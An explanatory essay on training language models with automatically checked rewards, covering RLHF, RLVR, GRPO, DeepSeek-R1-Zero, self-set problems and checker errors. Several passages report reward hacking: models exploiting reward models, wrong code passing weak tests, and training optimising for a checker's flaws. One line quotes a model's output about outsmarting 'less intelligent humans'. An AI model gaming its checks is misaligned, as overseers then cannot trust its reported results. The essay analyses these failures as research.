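# Learning from checkable tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the limits for local, subjective and first-hand knowledge

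## How language models are trained, and what makes an answer checkable

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train these models in several stages, and since late 2024 one of the most productive has been practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, a second program marks the attempt right or wrong without a person reading it, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This works very well for mathematics and code. It is less clear how well it works for other tasks, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no program that can mark the answer. Some of these questions still need human-labelled data, meaning answers, ratings or corrections that people supply. A common view is that all of them do, but for some,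 a human grader could not mark the answer either.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It learns language and many facts this way, but it does not yet answer questions. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

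Part of the difference comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers word by word. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose approach others followed, used about 10,000 examples, most written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most written by other models. The method's weakness is that somebody has to produce each ideal answer, and for tone or creativity there may be no single ideal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

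That observation is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase the reward, a number given to each of its attempts. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the rater preferred the second answer. The preferred answer was also the more accurate one in this case, but it need not be. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

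Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a checker where the reward model was. The name comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, who kept the RLHF set-up and swapped in a function that looks at a question *x* and an answer *y* and returns

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The Tülu training set held about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half were mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum length. The gains were modest, with the smallest Tülu model improving from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on a test of grade-school word problems. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then showed that the approach could achieve more at scale. Even for R1, the stages after pretraining used only about 5 per cent of the computing, and that share has been growing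 across the field since.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches judgement by using a program to check the model's answers. In practice, developers combine these methods. The final training stage for DeepSeek R1, for example, used checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for general conversation in the same run.

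### Four questions and three conditions

Consider four requests that a person might type into a chatbot:

- a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a single number;
- a function to write in Python, which must pass a set of tests;
- "Where should I eat near here tonight?"
- "What does swimming in cold water feel like?"

An answer is checkable when the question determines what counts as correct and a procedure can decide whether the answer meets that standard. The procedure must also take little effort to run and be hard to pass with a wrong answer.

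The mathematics problem determines what counts as right. So does the programming task, because its specification settles what a program must do, though thousands of different programs may satisfy it. Lambert's group dropped its original name for the method, which referred to "ground truth" rewards, because code often has no single true answer to compare with. The restaurant question is only half determined. "Near here" and "tonight" have definite meanings once someone knows where the speaker is and what day it is, but the question includes neither fact. "Should" has no definite meaning, because the best place depends on who is eating, their budget and what sort of day they have had. The question about cold water leaves open the temperature, the swimmer, and whether the question is about the first minute or the tenth. Some answers would still be bad, such as a description of gentle warmth,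 which would be wrong about nearly anyone's first plunge into a winter sea.

Lambert illustrates the procedure with one small example from mathematics and one from coding. In the first, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes 77 inside a marked box, and a short search pattern extracts the number and compares it with the answer key. In the second, the model writes a function to return the *n*th Fibonacci number, and a script checks that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes the two kinds of task. A coding task that comes with its own tests is checkable as it stands, while a competition problem becomes checkable only with privileged information, an answer key that the solver does not see. RLVR therefore needs no person to grade each attempt, but someone must still supply the key for such problems.

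Parts of the answer about the restaurant can be checked. Anyone can walk over and see whether it is open. Checking whether it was the best choice is harder, because nobody can eat dinner there and at all its rivals on the same evening. Getting into the cold water establishes how it felt to the person who got in, and another swimmer's different account would not refute that.

Answers must be easy to check because reinforcement learning requires so many of them to be judged. The settings for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 called for 400,000 attempts. A computer can easily run a few tests on each attempt, but nobody will phone restaurants that many times. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that a model can "practice" a task only if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each, none of which is possible with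 an evening out.

A check that is easy to run can still accept wrong answers. A program that returned the right values for 0, 1 and 10 and nonsense for every other input would pass all three of the Fibonacci tests. Training finds such gaps. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a tool for writing checkers, says the training loop then optimises for the flaw instead of the task.

### Does ease of checking predict progress?

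Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking the answer. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other claims are far easier to make than to check. Someone can write "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a second, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

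Preparation can widen the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking the answer. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players makes the well-known names quick to check, but an obscure name would still take work to confirm.

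Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this. The law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls a task verifiable when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with real quality, and the checker can rank solutions by how good they are. Apart from the ranking, these criteria are close to the three conditions above. A good checker makes training easier by speeding up learning, because developers can make many training updates that each carry a lot of information.

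The mechanism is plausible, but Wei's evidence for the law is weaker. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them, but also that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. If hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, solved benchmarks cannot show how well AI does on those tasks. The same problem affects *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of systems in which models set themselves problems. It found that the studies cluster in checkable domains and attributed this to the law. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if researchers simply chose domains where results are easy to measure. The law's wording also makes it harder to disprove, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task was not possible to solve.

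Evidence from outside Wei's essay is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of task AI can complete has doubled at broadly similar rates in nine benchmark domains. If progress were strictly proportional to ease of checking, those rates would probably vary more, unless the nine domains are about equally easy to check. That is quite possible, since each has a benchmark. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in July 2026 that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research on their own. By then, frontier models had matched or passed people at competition mathematics. This is the "jagged edge" that Wei predicted, though the evidence on research comes from only two case studies.

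Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, applied the idea to the whole US economy by having language models judge how feasible it would be to train an AI on each of 17,951 job tasks by reinforcement learning. Verification, one of their eight scales, runs from code that compiles to the contested outcomes of psychotherapy, and was among the lowest-scoring. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1 out of 100 and construction 7.6, largely because tasks that need a body, 43.9 per cent of the total, automatically scored zero. Travel agents, whose work borders on the restaurant question, ranked sixth of 894 occupations, presumably because much of their job is fares and bookings that a program can check. These scores estimate what developers could train an AI to do, and don't record any actual training.

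Tasks can also become checkable. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, on the same blog, Wei extends the rule to tasks outside computing, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, if people build ways to measure results quickly and at scale. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, likewise argues that the more verifiable a task is, the more developers can improve a model at it. Writing, which Kyars gives as an example of a task that is extremely hard to verify, has no obvious measuring tool that people could build.

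### Why a checker may be missing

Whether anyone can build a missing checker depends on why it is missing. The reason may be practical. Most tasks that developers collect from real use arrive without a checker, according to *Veritas*, and writing one is slow and expensive. The harder cases are of three kinds, which people tend to lump together as "subjective".

Whether the noodle bar on the corner opens on Mondays is as definite a matter as the sum of the primes below 20, but reasoning alone can't settle it because the answer depends on a fact out in the world. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well language models solve problems with how well they check solutions. Sudoku, logic puzzles and competition mathematics were easier to check than to solve. For factual recall, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

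A human rater at a desk has the same problem. To grade an answer about the noodle bar's hours, the rater has to look them up, and once someone has done that, a program can compare the answer with the record. Grading the answer requires the record far more than the rater's opinion. Opinions about such facts also go out of date. The rater who preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa may have been right, but a model that learned the name from that comparison would keep giving it after someone else took office. The bison diet is like the noodle bar in that there is a fact about whether it works, but the record would take years to compile.

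When two restaurants are both open and close by, which is better depends on the diner. One wants quiet and another wants a crowd, so no register can settle the question. Human labels can supply the missing information here, because the question is about people's preferences. But Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next, so a reward model that pools it will favour what raters tend to like, which may not suit the person asking.

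The question about cold water differs from the others because answering it means describing an experience. Two swimmers may describe the same lake on the same morning differently and both be accurate, since each is describing what happened to them. Their accounts are evidence of what the swim was like, whereas a rater's preference for a well-written paragraph about lakes is not. A language model has never swum, but it can pass on what swimmers have written. A program could check a collection of their accounts to see whether swimmers commonly mention gasping for breath, because that is a question about records, like the one about opening hours.

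Which restaurant is better and how the water feels are subjective, but a restaurant's opening hours are a matter of fact. Calling all three subjective has practical consequences, because a single reply can contain all three kinds of claim. For example, a chatbot might recommend the noodle bar on the corner, say that it is open until eleven, call it better than the pizzeria and add that the broth warms you right through. A rater may find this friendly and helpful and give it full marks even if the noodle bar closed last year.

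## How a model learns from its own checked answers

When a model trains against a checker, it writes several answers to each problem. The answers differ because the model generates them partly at random. The checker marks each one, and training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers like those that passed more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model regularly writes solutions it used to find only occasionally.

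In this loop, the model has to find a correct answer by trial and error, and the checker only picks that answer out. The method therefore needs no human solutions, but it can stall when every answer is wrong, because the checker has no correct answer to pick out.

### Keeping only the correct answers

The simplest way to use the marks is to discard every answer that failed and fine-tune on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. They gave it a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, and had it attempt every question in a training set. They then fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and had the improved model try the questions again.

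One dataset, CommonsenseQA, includes the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" Answers to this question can be checked only because people wrote answer options and marked "grocery cart" as correct. GPT-J reached 72.5 per cent on the dataset, close to the 73.0 per cent scored by a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer without reasoning. GPT-J also reached 89.5 per cent on adding numbers of up to five digits after 16 rounds of training, compared with 76.3 per cent for a version trained on sums without written reasoning.

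The filter checked only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and presumably some bad reasoning passed because it happened to reach the right option.

A more serious problem was that GPT-J stopped improving once it stopped solving new questions, because the questions it failed added nothing to the next round's training data. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by telling the model the right answer, asking for reasoning that led to it, and then training on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. They called this rationalization. It made learning faster on the addition task, though reasoning written to justify a known answer is not always reasoning that would have found it.

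Developers still filter in this way. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe sampling several solutions per problem and keeping only the correct ones. This gave them about 600,000 examples for one of R1's later training stages.

### Comparing answers within a group

Throwing away the failures wastes information. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses them too. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) For each problem the model writes a group of *G* answers, and the checker gives them the rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

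A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose the problem is to sum the primes below 20 and the model writes eight answers. Two of them give 77, which is correct, and receive a reward of 1. The other six are wrong and receive 0. For example, one includes 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another omits 19 and gets 58. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The larger upward pushes on the two correct answers balance the smaller downward pushes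 on the six wrong ones.

The same sum for other results, where *p* is the share of the eight answers that are correct, gives:

| Correct answers out of 8 | p | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.109 |
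| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO gives a correct answer much more weight when the model rarely solves the problem, and a problem it solves on every attempt adds nothing. Filtering instead favors easy problems. If a developer samples eight answers to each problem and keeps all the correct ones, an easy problem that the model solved every time adds eight examples to the training set, and a hard problem that it solved once adds one.

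When all eight answers get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so the formula's numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, and training software treats the result as zero. A problem with a pass rate of 0 or 1 therefore doesn't change the model. For a pass rate p between 0 and 1, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time.

That quantity also affects how quickly the pass rate improves. If training raises the log-odds of success on a problem by a small amount δ, the pass rate p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. The gain is 0.25δ at a pass rate of one half, but only about 0.01δ at one in a hundred. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the average size of the advantages in a group 2√(p(1 − p)). That shrinks more slowly than p(1 − p) as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. Very hard problems have another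 disadvantage, which is that most groups may contain no successes. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 will contain a success, and the computing spent on the rest produces no signal.

Every token in an answer (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model writes one after another) gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a dead end, training reinforces the dead end too. This should mostly average out over many samples, because dead ends also appear in wrong answers.

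GRPO also limits each update in two ways. It caps how much an update can gain from changing the probability of any single answer, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has similar limits but needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's mean instead. Guo and colleagues found that PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computing.

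### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best public demonstration of the loop is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of the R1 model. R1's training combined several methods, but Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. They skipped that step because they thought human solutions, which often leave out the checking and rethinking a solver needs, might hold the model back.

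The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. A short template required it to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to following the template and to answering correctly, which was checked with answer keys and tests. Guo and colleagues used no reward model here because they had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, it produced about 5.3 million answers, none of which a person marked. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. Guo and colleagues put the rental cost at $202,000, which excludes the much larger cost of making the base model.

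On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. (Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9.) The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had rewarded length or self-correction, so these habits presumably spread because answers with them passed the check more often. When Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, the score jumped.

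R1-Zero's progress on problems of different difficulty followed the pattern expected from the p(1 − p) argument. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, its accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. Its accuracy on the hardest level kept rising, from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The model may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining. DeepSeek removed any pretraining text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this would miss a paraphrase. The concern is reasonable for AIME 2024, whose questions came out before the base model's knowledge cutoff of July 2024. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which took place after the cutoff, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

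R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. For R1, the developers added a reward for sticking to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores, as one would expect if the checker's scoring had never depended on whether a person could follow the working.

These scores are now far behind the best. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100 per cent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder contest than the AIME. In September, according to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, where the best score had been about 5 per cent in July 2025. In coding, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals for university programmers, one more than the best human team. Models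 now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Leading developers say little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from the loop rather than from larger models or better pretraining.

### Where the problems come from

A problem stops being useful for training once the model can reliably solve it. The better the training works, the sooner the model needs harder problems.

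People have written most of the problems. R1's reinforcement learning used 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of which a program had generated. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to mark them.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DE-Venus* that reference answers take a lot of labour to write, especially in fields with few experts, and that training wastes computing on questions the model has already mastered or has no chance of solving. Their software selects which questions to train on and which to pay someone to answer. In some of their tests on mathematics and general reasoning, models that used 10 per cent of the reference answers did better than models that used all of them. Training still used the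 remaining questions, with the model's own answers helping to supply the missing labels.

A program can also write the problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each generator produces as many new problems as needed, has its own checker, and lets users adjust the difficulty, for example by changing the number of nodes in a graph. After training on the mathematical generators, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it gained only half a point (76.2 to 76.7), and a Llama model of similar size gained little on either test. Generated problems can replace some human-written ones, but how much they help depends on the model and the test.

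The difficulty settings make it easy to arrange a curriculum. In one experiment, models learned to spell words backwards. One model started on three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever it got more than 70 per cent right, while another saw words of every length from the beginning. The first learned faster and ended up better, even on the longest words. However, this task has one obvious difficulty setting, word length, and most subjects have no equivalent.

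If a problem is too hard to give a model any training signal, a developer can add easier, related problems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, trained on variations of the hard problem it was trying to solve. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) gives an example from machine-learning engineering, in which the task was to build a model for an old data-science competition called "Random Acts of Pizza". A 7-billion-parameter model made no progress when it trained on that competition alone, but began to improve on it when it also trained on two others.

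Jiang and colleagues' own method turns the model's earlier attempts at competition problems into new tasks. Each task is to improve on one attempt, and the reward is the size of the improvement. The system stores these tasks and favours the ones whose group of answers had the highest variance in reward. For answers marked only right or wrong, this variance is again p(1 − p). GRPO already collects these rewards, so choosing tasks this way requires no extra computing.

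### Models that set their own problems

A model can also invent the problems it learns from. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model both sets and solves the problems, and a program that runs Python code checks its work.

Every task is about a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The setter writes a program and an input. The solver then gets one of three kinds of question:

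- given the program and the input, predict the output;
- given the program and the output, find an input that produces it;
- given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Before a proposal becomes a task, the referee checks that the program runs without errors and returns something, doesn't use packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output when run twice. The design works because running the program also produces the answer key, so the setter doesn't need to be able to answer its own question.

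The same referee checks the solver's answers. In one task, the setter had written a program that searches a list of numbers for a run that adds up to a target, and the solver had to find an input that made it return 1. The solver worked through several lists that failed before settling on 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. The setter had used a different input, but the answer counted as correct because the program returned 1. For the third kind of question, the referee holds back half of the examples so that the solver can't pass by writing a program that just lists the answers it has seen.

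The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The setter gets 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This rule doesn't quite match the earlier argument about learning signal. The setter gets 0.875 for a task the solver manages once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it manages half the time, although the variance of the solver's reward is more than twice as high on the second task. Zhao and colleagues say they aim for moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the setter the highest rewards for tasks the solver rarely solves.

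Training started with only one example, a program that returns its input. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B then improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. The combined score was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated problems.

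That comparison slightly favours the method, because the two systems started from different versions of Qwen. When Zhao and colleagues started theirs from the general-purpose version, as the earlier model had, it averaged 46.8. The earlier model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6. Training on self-set problems therefore came close to training on human ones but didn't beat it, still a remarkable result for a system that began with one trivial program. The setter's reward also mattered less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the setter for tasks without training it, the average fell by only 1.4 points.

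Other designs reward the problem-setter for something else. In R-Zero, two copies of a model compete, and one tries to challenge the other. *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the challenger with a coach that is rewarded more when its pupil improves. The coach's reward for a problem is the pupil's average reward on it, multiplied by the change in the pupil's accuracy on a fixed set of contest questions after the training step. The system has no answer key, so it treats the pupil's most common answer as correct, and it keeps only problems on which between 20 and 80 per cent of the pupil's answers agree with that one. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 35.8 to 40.7 with the coach, and to 36.9 with R-Zero.

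In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the setter writes a task and predicts how often the solver, which is the same model, will succeed. Its reward is 1 minus the size of its error. A setter could score well by writing trivial tasks and predicting success every time, so the prompt also asks for medium difficulty. At first the predictions were poor and the tasks too easy. Both improved over the first part of training, and the solver's success rate settled at around 60 per cent. With some help from a larger model, a 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 21.0 to 32.3.

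Zhang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same small model, and its mathematics score rose by only 1.3 points, compared with the 7.7 that Zhao and colleagues had reported. The two groups average their tests slightly differently, but that explains little of the gap. Results in this area seem to depend a good deal on who runs the experiment and for how long, and researchers have no particular incentive to get the best results from a rival method.

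### Plateaus and loss of variety

Loops of this kind have tended to level off so far, though Zhao and colleagues hoped they could continue indefinitely. In their tests, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on the kinds of task it was practising after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can only set problems based on what it already knows, so its tasks stop getting harder once it has used up that knowledge.

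To get round this, the system could send a task to a model about ten times larger and train on the solution when all its own attempts had failed and the task looked both hard and unfamiliar. It did so for 157 of 12,800 tasks, and scored 32.3 on mathematics with those solutions and 28.0 without them. Choosing the tasks at random brought almost no benefit. Roughly doubling the amount of help removed the gain, possibly because the larger model's solutions disrupted the smaller model's own way of reasoning.

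Competition between setter and solver can also fail. Li and colleagues warn that a setter trying to defeat the solver may start writing nonsensical problems, since these are hard to solve. When they tried R-Zero on four models, two improved, one got slightly worse (21.3 to 20.5), and the fourth never learned to act as a setter. These results again come from the makers of a competing system.

Loss of variety is a subtler problem. If a model can solve a problem in two ways and tries one more often, that one is rewarded more often and the other gradually disappears. The answers in a group then become more alike, so they are more likely to be all right or all wrong, and in either case the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Jiang and colleagues treat this narrowing as a known tendency of reinforcement learning and counter it in two ways. They sometimes ask the model for an answer that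 differs substantially from its last one, and they give more weight to answers far from their group's average.

Variety matters for setters too. Absolute Zero shows the setter some of its past tasks and asks for something different. Zhao and colleagues found that the mathematics score fell by about five points without those examples. Researchers also disagree about whether the loop adds any new ability or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

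### What people still supply

Every one of these loops still depends on things that people made, although people no longer grade the answers and, in some systems, no longer write the questions. Titles such as *Absolute Zero* and phrases such as "data-free" wrongly suggest that the process no longer involves people.

| System | Who sets the problems | What decides whether an answer is right | What people provided |
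|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues' STaR | People, or a simple program for sums | An answer key | Questions, keys and a few worked examples |
| R1-Zero, by Guo and colleagues | Mostly people | An answer key or hidden tests | Exam and contest problems, reference answers, tests |
| Reasoning Gym, by Stojanovski and colleagues | A program | A program | More than 100 generators with their checkers |
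| Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues | The model | Running the code | One seed program, the prompts, the safety rules |
| CPMöbius, by Li and colleagues | A second model | The most common answer | 4,000 warm-up problems and a set of contest questions |
| Self-aware training, by Zhang and colleagues | The model | Running the code | The prompts and the choice of a larger model to help |

The table omits the largest contribution, pretraining, because every system has it. Before R1-Zero's training began, DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit this pretraining for the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions. They add that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning from those models.

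The gains from the loop depend heavily on the starting model. Absolute Zero raised the mathematics score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 15.2 points, but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, by only 3.4. The procedure was the same for both, so the difference must come from what the two models had learned beforehand.

Small amounts of existing data can also matter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "data-free" describes only the stage in which coach and pupil train together, and that they first trained the coach on 4,000 existing problems. With this warm-up, one pupil's score rose from 23.3 to 28.8. Without it, the score reached only 23.7, so nearly all of the gain from the "data-free" stage depended on the earlier data. The coach's reward also depended on people, because it was based on the pupil's progress on questions from the American Mathematics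 Competitions.

Tests for code can also depend on human work that is easy to overlook. For one stage of R1, Guo and colleagues needed tests for about 7,700 contest problems whose official tests were not public. They had a language model write candidate tests, then checked them against submissions from years of contests. They used correct submissions to remove invalid tests and faulty submissions to find the tests that caught mistakes.

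People also have to monitor what the model writes, because the Python program that checks its work checks only the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama model, while training on its own tasks, occasionally wrote alarming passages, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The checker is probably the hardest part of this method to replace. A model could easily invent a million detailed questions about where to eat, but it has nothing like the Python interpreter, which can find the answer to a new coding question in a fraction of a second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future systems might use the web, simulators or the real world to check answers. A web page could settle whether a noodle bar opens on Mondays, if someone has kept the page up to date.

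## Automatic checkers and their errors

A checker compares a model's output with a stand-in for success, such as an answer key, a set of test inputs or an entry in a database. The stand-in can be wrong or incomplete, so checkers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that which kind a checker tends to make depends on what it compares and who built it.

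### Matching a final answer

For a mathematics problem, the checker extracts the final answer from the model's response, rewrites it and the answer key in a standard form, and tests whether they are equal. It ignores the working, so a response with faulty reasoning can pass if its final answer is correct, as could happen with STaR.

Most errors by rule-based checkers are false negatives, meaning correct answers marked wrong, because the same answer can be written in many ways. In one example from *TinyV* (2025), the key was "f(x) = 2 x" and the checker rejected "f(x)=2x" because of the spaces. In another, it rejected ∞ because the key had +∞. These checkers use hand-written rules to decide which expressions are equivalent, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that such rules also struggle with units. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99 per cent of the answers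 these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58 per cent of them.

Small differences in how a checker is set up can greatly change which answers it accepts. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of common checkers on answer keys rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The share accepted ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same problems and reward different answers. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

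### Running tests

For code, the checker runs the model's program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Here false positives are the main problem, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. HumanEval, for example, is a set of short Python exercises. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, models' scores fell by up to 28.9 per cent.

Larger tasks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. That attacker was looking for loopholes, but some ordinary attempts also pass despite being wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that pass weak tests and read like honest attempts.

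Writing more tests helps only if the new tests are right. In one study, 61.9 per cent of the replacement tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct fix. Another study examined programs that had passed the original tests for a set of Python problems but failed an extended set of tests. Only about half of these programs were actually wrong.

### Checking a formal proof

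Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The kernel needs no answer key, and getting an invalid proof past it is very hard because it rejects any proof with a gap.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned from this checker. At each step, a 3-billion-parameter model reads the current assumptions and the goals still to prove, then proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Lean either carries out the tactic and shows the new goals or reports an error. A search program explores many sequences of tactics, and each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs.

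The system needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about 1 million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. A small translation error can make a true statement false. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are declared as natural numbers.

Mistranslations mattered less for training than one might expect, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim, and AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving it. In the main stage of training, Hubert and colleagues had the system attempt a disproof half the time.

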